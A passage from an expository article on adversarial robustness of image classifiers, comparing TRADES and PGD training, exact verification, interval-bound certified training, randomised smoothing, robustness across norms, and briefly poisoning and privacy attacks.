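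Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The KL divergence, the sum of pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, measures how much a second list q differs from p and is zero if they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the prediction when the image is perturbed within the budget.

The mixed objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014 can take a similar form. It equals

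L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·[L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y)],

which is the clean loss plus a penalty on the rise in loss. The weight of that penalty can't exceed 1, whereas β is usually between 3 and 6. Suppose there are two classes and a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The mixed objective adds 0.20 to the clean loss of 0.11 at α = 0.5. TRADES adds 1.13 at β = 5.

TRADES also penalises changes that the mixed objective ignores. If a perturbation changes the prediction for a cat image from "probably a dog" to "probably a truck" while the probability of "cat" stays at 0.2, the loss does not rise and the mixed objective adds nothing, but TRADES penalises the change even though both answers are wrong. Its attack doesn't need a label, which removes one source of label leaking. The attack has to start from a random point near the clean image, because the KL divergence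 is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero.

On RobustBench, the original TRADES network scores 84.92% on clean images and 53.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for PGD training with the same architecture. The loss function may not explain all of the nine-point gap under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues, who had found that no other remedy for overfitting clearly beat early stopping, trained a network that scores 53.42%, although it is twice as wide.

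Bartoldson et al. and Wu et al. both trained their record networks with TRADES, which uses β to weight its robustness penalty. A larger β is supposed to increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but the effect depends on the network. When Wu et al. raised β from 2 to 6 for ViT-B/2, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

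Another approach is to combine the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. The best such combination on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, MixedNUTS, reaches 83.08% accuracy on clean images and 41.80% under an attack adapted to it. The best single network has slightly higher robust accuracy, 42.66%, but its clean accuracy is 75.22%.

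## 2017–2026: what is proved, and which attacks lie outside the training

An AutoAttack score of 75% means that all four of its attacks failed on three quarters of the test images. A better attack might succeed on some of those images. A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, but exact proofs are feasible only for small networks, and networks trained to make their robustness provable are much less accurate on photographs. Neither scores nor proofs cover attacks outside the budget, and some of these defeat an adversarially trained network about as easily as an ordinary one.

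### The conditional guarantee

If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class has more than half the probability under every perturbation within the budget, so none of them changes the network's answer. This holds for any network, however it was trained.

The condition is stricter than necessary. With ten classes, the correct one can be the top prediction with a probability just above 10%, which is a loss just below ln 10 (2.303). Above 2.303, the prediction is always wrong. Between ln 2 (0.693) and 2.303, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

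The adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues averages the worst-case loss over images, so a small value can still hide a high loss on some of them. If the average is 0.1, up to 0.1/0.693 of the images, or 14%, could have a worst-case loss of 0.693 or more. A small adversarial loss therefore guarantees less than Mądry and colleagues wrote, which was that no allowed attack will fool the network.

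Adversarial training does not guarantee even this much, because a guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss and an attack gives only a lower bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from a small MNIST network that seemed robust. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the network's classification of an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two.

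Test images are also new to the network. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds of attack at once. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but the best was only 61.1% accurate on test images when the attacker could use either kind. Even a proof of robustness for every training image would not cover the test images, because each proof applies to one image.

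### Exact verification

A ReLU network is linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off. A verifier can therefore encode the question "does any image within distance d of x get the label t?" as a set of linear constraints plus one on/off choice per ReLU, and search through the choices. In the worst case, each ReLU doubles the number of combinations to search.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to test PGD training. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They trained one copy normally and one with PGD, then tried to make each copy misclassify ten test images as each of the nine wrong digits, for 90 cases per network.

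In each case they began with an adversarial example from a strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner. They asked Reluplex whether a closer one existed and narrowed the range by binary search until it was less than 0.001 wide. Reluplex finished 38 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. These are the average L∞ distances for the 35 cases that it finished on both:

| Network | Found by the gradient attack | Proved minimum |
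|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| PGD-trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |

PGD training made the smallest successful perturbation 4.2 times as large on average. The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but 423% is the ratio, not the increase. No future attack can undo the gain in these cases, so PGD training did more than make existing attacks fail.

The result is narrow, however. In 7 of the 35 cases, PGD training reduced the smallest adversarial perturbation, by 12.8% on average. The comparison leaves out 55 cases in which Reluplex ran out of time on at least one network, and those may differ from the rest. The average smallest perturbation of 0.165 is also only a little over half the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, so many of these perturbations would succeed within that budget.

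The experiment also compared the distances found by the attack with the proved minimums. On both networks, the minimum was on average 11–12% lower, so PGD training had not made this attack less reliable. In individual cases it was 30% or 40% lower. Taking random steps before the attack helped little in these cases, but a small step towards the true minimum did help. This is a reason for caution about random restarts, since many of them can miss the same adversarial example.

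Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the others. The classifier's robust accuracy at this ε is therefore exactly 95.62%. Their verifier also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed.

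Network size is not the only obstacle to proving robustness. Gowal and colleagues gave a similar verifier up to ten minutes per image, then used a faster, approximate method if it ran out of time. Within these limits, they could not prove anything useful about MNIST networks trained with PGD. One of these networks may well be robust, since it misclassified only 1.34% of images under PGD at ε = 0.1.

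### Training on an upper bound

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs lie within r of their centres μ, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where W contains the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the layer's biases. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

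An invented network with two neurons shows what this bound can and cannot do. The image has two pixels, both 0.5, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1),

margin = 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂.

There are two classes, and the classifier is correct when the margin is positive. On the clean image both neurons are off, so the margin is 1.

With ε = 0.2, the difference between the pixels can range from −0.4 to 0.4. The input to each ReLU therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.3, and its output between 0 and 0.3. The interval method allows both neurons to reach 0.3 together, which gives a lowest margin of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. They can't both reach 0.3, because one does so only when x₁ is larger and the other only when x₂ is larger. The true lowest margin is 0.4.

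A gradient attack from the clean image makes the opposite error. Both neurons are off there, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move. The table gives the resulting losses, to be compared with the threshold of 0.693:

| Budget | Loss found by the attack | True worst-case loss | Interval upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.437 |
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| 0.35 | 0.313 | 0.798 | 1.620 |

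At 0.1 the interval bound proves the image safe. At 0.2 the image is still safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it. At 0.35 an adversarial example exists, but the attack misses it. PGD with a random start would find it about 73% of the time, because it fails only when it starts where both neurons are off.

To train with these bounds, Gowal and colleagues built a worst-case set of logits, with the lowest possible value for the correct class and the highest possible value for every other class. Their loss is

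κ·(loss on the clean logits) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case logits).

The training schedule gradually lowered κ from 1 to ½ and raised ε from zero, because training was unstable otherwise. The bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for seven-step PGD training and 1.5 for ordinary training.

Interval bounds are usually very loose, but the network adapts to them during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval bound on the error rate was 68.44%, and the much slower exact verifier lowered that bound only to 67.96%. The table compares the method with PGD training. The ImageNet images are reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the attack is PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts.

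| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.41% | 98.66% | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval bounds | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Interval bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

On MNIST, requiring a proof of robustness barely lowers accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the proved accuracy is 91.95%, higher than the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD. On photographs, requiring a proof lowers accuracy substantially, even at a budget of 1/255.

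On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the proved accuracy in 2018 was 32.0%, while the best PGD-trained network that Gowal and colleagues cited had 47.0% under 20-step PGD. The attack-tested record had risen to 74.97% by 2025. The 43-point gap between that record and the 2018 proved accuracy overstates how much accuracy is lost to certification, because the newer network is far larger and its training included 50 million synthetic images. Certified training has also advanced since 2018, though it still relies on interval bounds, which are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

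Other methods bound the network's output with sloping lines instead of fixed intervals, which usually gives tighter bounds. *Position* (2025), a critique of certification as a security measure, notes that bound-propagation methods worked for only a limited range of architectures until very recently.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an existing network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

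The best-known version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the same answer with probability at least p > ½, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.32.

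Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. Each certificate therefore has some chance of being wrong, for example 0.1%, in which case up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.81σ.

This certificate suits L2 budgets better than L∞ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so R must be at least 1.74 to cover the usual L∞ budget. With σ = 0.25, R reaches only 0.95 even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. Stronger noise would allow a larger R but make the images harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to an adversarially trained network used without smoothing.

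### Larger budgets and simple thresholds

A network can lose much of its robustness when perturbations slightly exceed the limit used in training. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran many attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and kept the best result for each image. The network classified 88% of images correctly at ε = 0.3, but only 50% at about 0.34. The decline on CIFAR-10 is more gradual. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a network trained at 2/255 kept part of its robustness at 8/255.

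Schott and colleagues also tested how closely a much simpler defence could match the MNIST result. They set pixel values below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1 before passing the image to an ordinary convolutional network. This step undoes any change of up to 0.3 to a black or white pixel. The table shows accuracy on attacked images and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels.

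| Network | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary with threshold | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |

By the median L∞ distance, the threshold works as well as PGD training. At 0.3, PGD training is 24 points better, so whether PGD training is "not much better than simple input binarization" depends on the measure. One likely reason for the gap is that the edges of a digit contain grey pixels, which a change of 0.3 can push across 0.5. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) also reports that binarisation gives robustness similar to adversarial training on MNIST, with less training time. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of a PGD-trained network and found that it had learned thresholds too.

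Thresholds can also make a network too insensitive. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes changes of less than 0.5 per pixel that turn a digit into a different one for a human reader. The two images are identical after binarisation, so the network confidently gives both the original label. Under the formal definition, the network has resisted an attack, although its answer is now wrong. This would also count as a success in a proof of robustness, which relies on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the true class.

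### Other norms

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Tramèr and Boneh used a budget of 10 on MNIST, which lets an attacker turn ten black pixels white. An L∞ budget of 0.3 rules this out because no pixel can change by more than 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one or several types of attack, then tested each network on 1,000 images, using both gradient attacks and attacks that use only the network's answers. The last column shows the results when the attacker picks the most harmful type for each image.

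| Training attack | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Worst of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

L∞ training leaves the network about as vulnerable to L1 and L2 attacks as an undefended one. Training on whichever of the three attacks causes the highest loss gives much better overall protection, but accuracy against each attack is about 16 to 19 points lower than in a network trained for that attack alone. This method also takes more computation, since the program must run every attack on every image.

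On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 16.4% under L1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255. A network trained against L1 attacks transferred better, keeping 66.2% under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L∞ attacks. A network trained against both kept 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them.

The MNIST experiments also revealed gradient masking in a PGD-trained network. The L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD attacks but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the learned thresholds. Background pixels are black, and the main filters ignore any value below 0.3, so their gradient there is zero. An L∞ attack within the budget could not raise a black pixel above the threshold. An L2 attack could, but the gradient does not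 indicate which pixels to raise, much as in the two-neuron example.

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD and reported that it resisted L2 perturbations well, even at a size of 4.5. Schott and colleagues corrected this result with the Boundary Attack, which found adversarial examples at a median distance of 1.4, where the PGD test had suggested more than 5.

PGD scores can rank two defences in the wrong order. Under L2 PGD, the L2-trained network scored 74.7% and the L∞-trained network 78.1%. Under all the L2 attacks together, the L2-trained network scored 71.8% and the L∞-trained network 11.3%. The L2-trained network was more robust because its training had missed the solution with the lower training loss. The networks trained on all three attacks learned thresholds, and their gradients also misled L1 and L2 attacks.

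### Why no classifier may resist every norm

Part of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off for the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In that problem, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually equals the label, and 900 weak features are each slightly correlated with the label. With the numbers used earlier, an L∞ perturbation of 0.2 reverses the correlation of every weak feature but cannot change the sign of the strong one. An L1 perturbation of 2 can flip the strong feature, but reversing all the weak ones would require an L1 perturbation of 180.

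An L∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an example with label +1, leaving it with the strong feature of a positive example and the weak features of a negative one. An L1 attacker can produce exactly the same statistics by flipping the strong feature of an example with label −1. A classifier that handles one of these attacks well must therefore fail on the other, and its average accuracy over the two can't exceed 50%, the same as guessing.

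Photographs do not have this structure, and the 61.1% on CIFAR-10 is above that limit. The proof shows that robustness to one norm can require features that are fragile under another, but not how large the conflict is on real images.

### Rotations, patches and unforeseen distortions

A rotation or a small shift changes many pixels by large amounts but leaves the object recognisable. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attack that could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels. Their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for an undefended one. A network trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83%, but its accuracy under L∞ attacks was 0.0%.

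Training on both pixel changes and rotation-and-shift attacks raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could choose either type. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and shift with half the allowed pixel change. On MNIST, the same kind of combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Combining L∞ and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, such a mixture would not help the attacker. If one full perturbation lowers the margin by A and the other by B, a half-and-half mixture lowers it by their average, which is never more than the larger of the two. This argument does not apply to rotations, because they do not add up in this way.

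A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, replaces a small area of the image with any values the attacker likes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out such large changes, so training within that budget never includes patches. The closest evidence comes from L0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change but not by how much. With 12 pixels to change, these attacks fooled Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network on every image, and the median attack needed only 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. The attacks could change pixels anywhere in the image, so a patch of 12 neighbouring pixels would probably do less damage.

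Even training on every known attack would not cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a test that uses attacks absent from training, including four new ones. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to such attacks, and that testing against L∞ attacks alone gave a narrow measure of robustness.

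### Attacks on the training data and on privacy

Everything so far concerns an attacker who changes an image after the classifier has been trained. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), calls this evasion and lists adversarial training among the defences. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy also covers poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems, and describes mitigations and their limitations for each category.

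Poisoning changes the training data. Adversarial training relies on the labels in the training set, so if an attacker has relabelled some of the images, the network learns the wrong labels for those images and their perturbed versions. A network could pass every test in the previous sections and still have learned these errors.

Proofs against poisoning have to cover the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses interval bounds to track the lowest and highest possible value of each weight throughout training. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to attackers who change training labels. Both use the same tools as the proofs for images, but a guarantee against poisoning does not imply one against adversarial images, or vice versa.

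Privacy attacks try to extract information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular photograph. The worst-case loss measures only how much an attacker can raise the error on an image, so lowering it gives no assurance that such information stays private.
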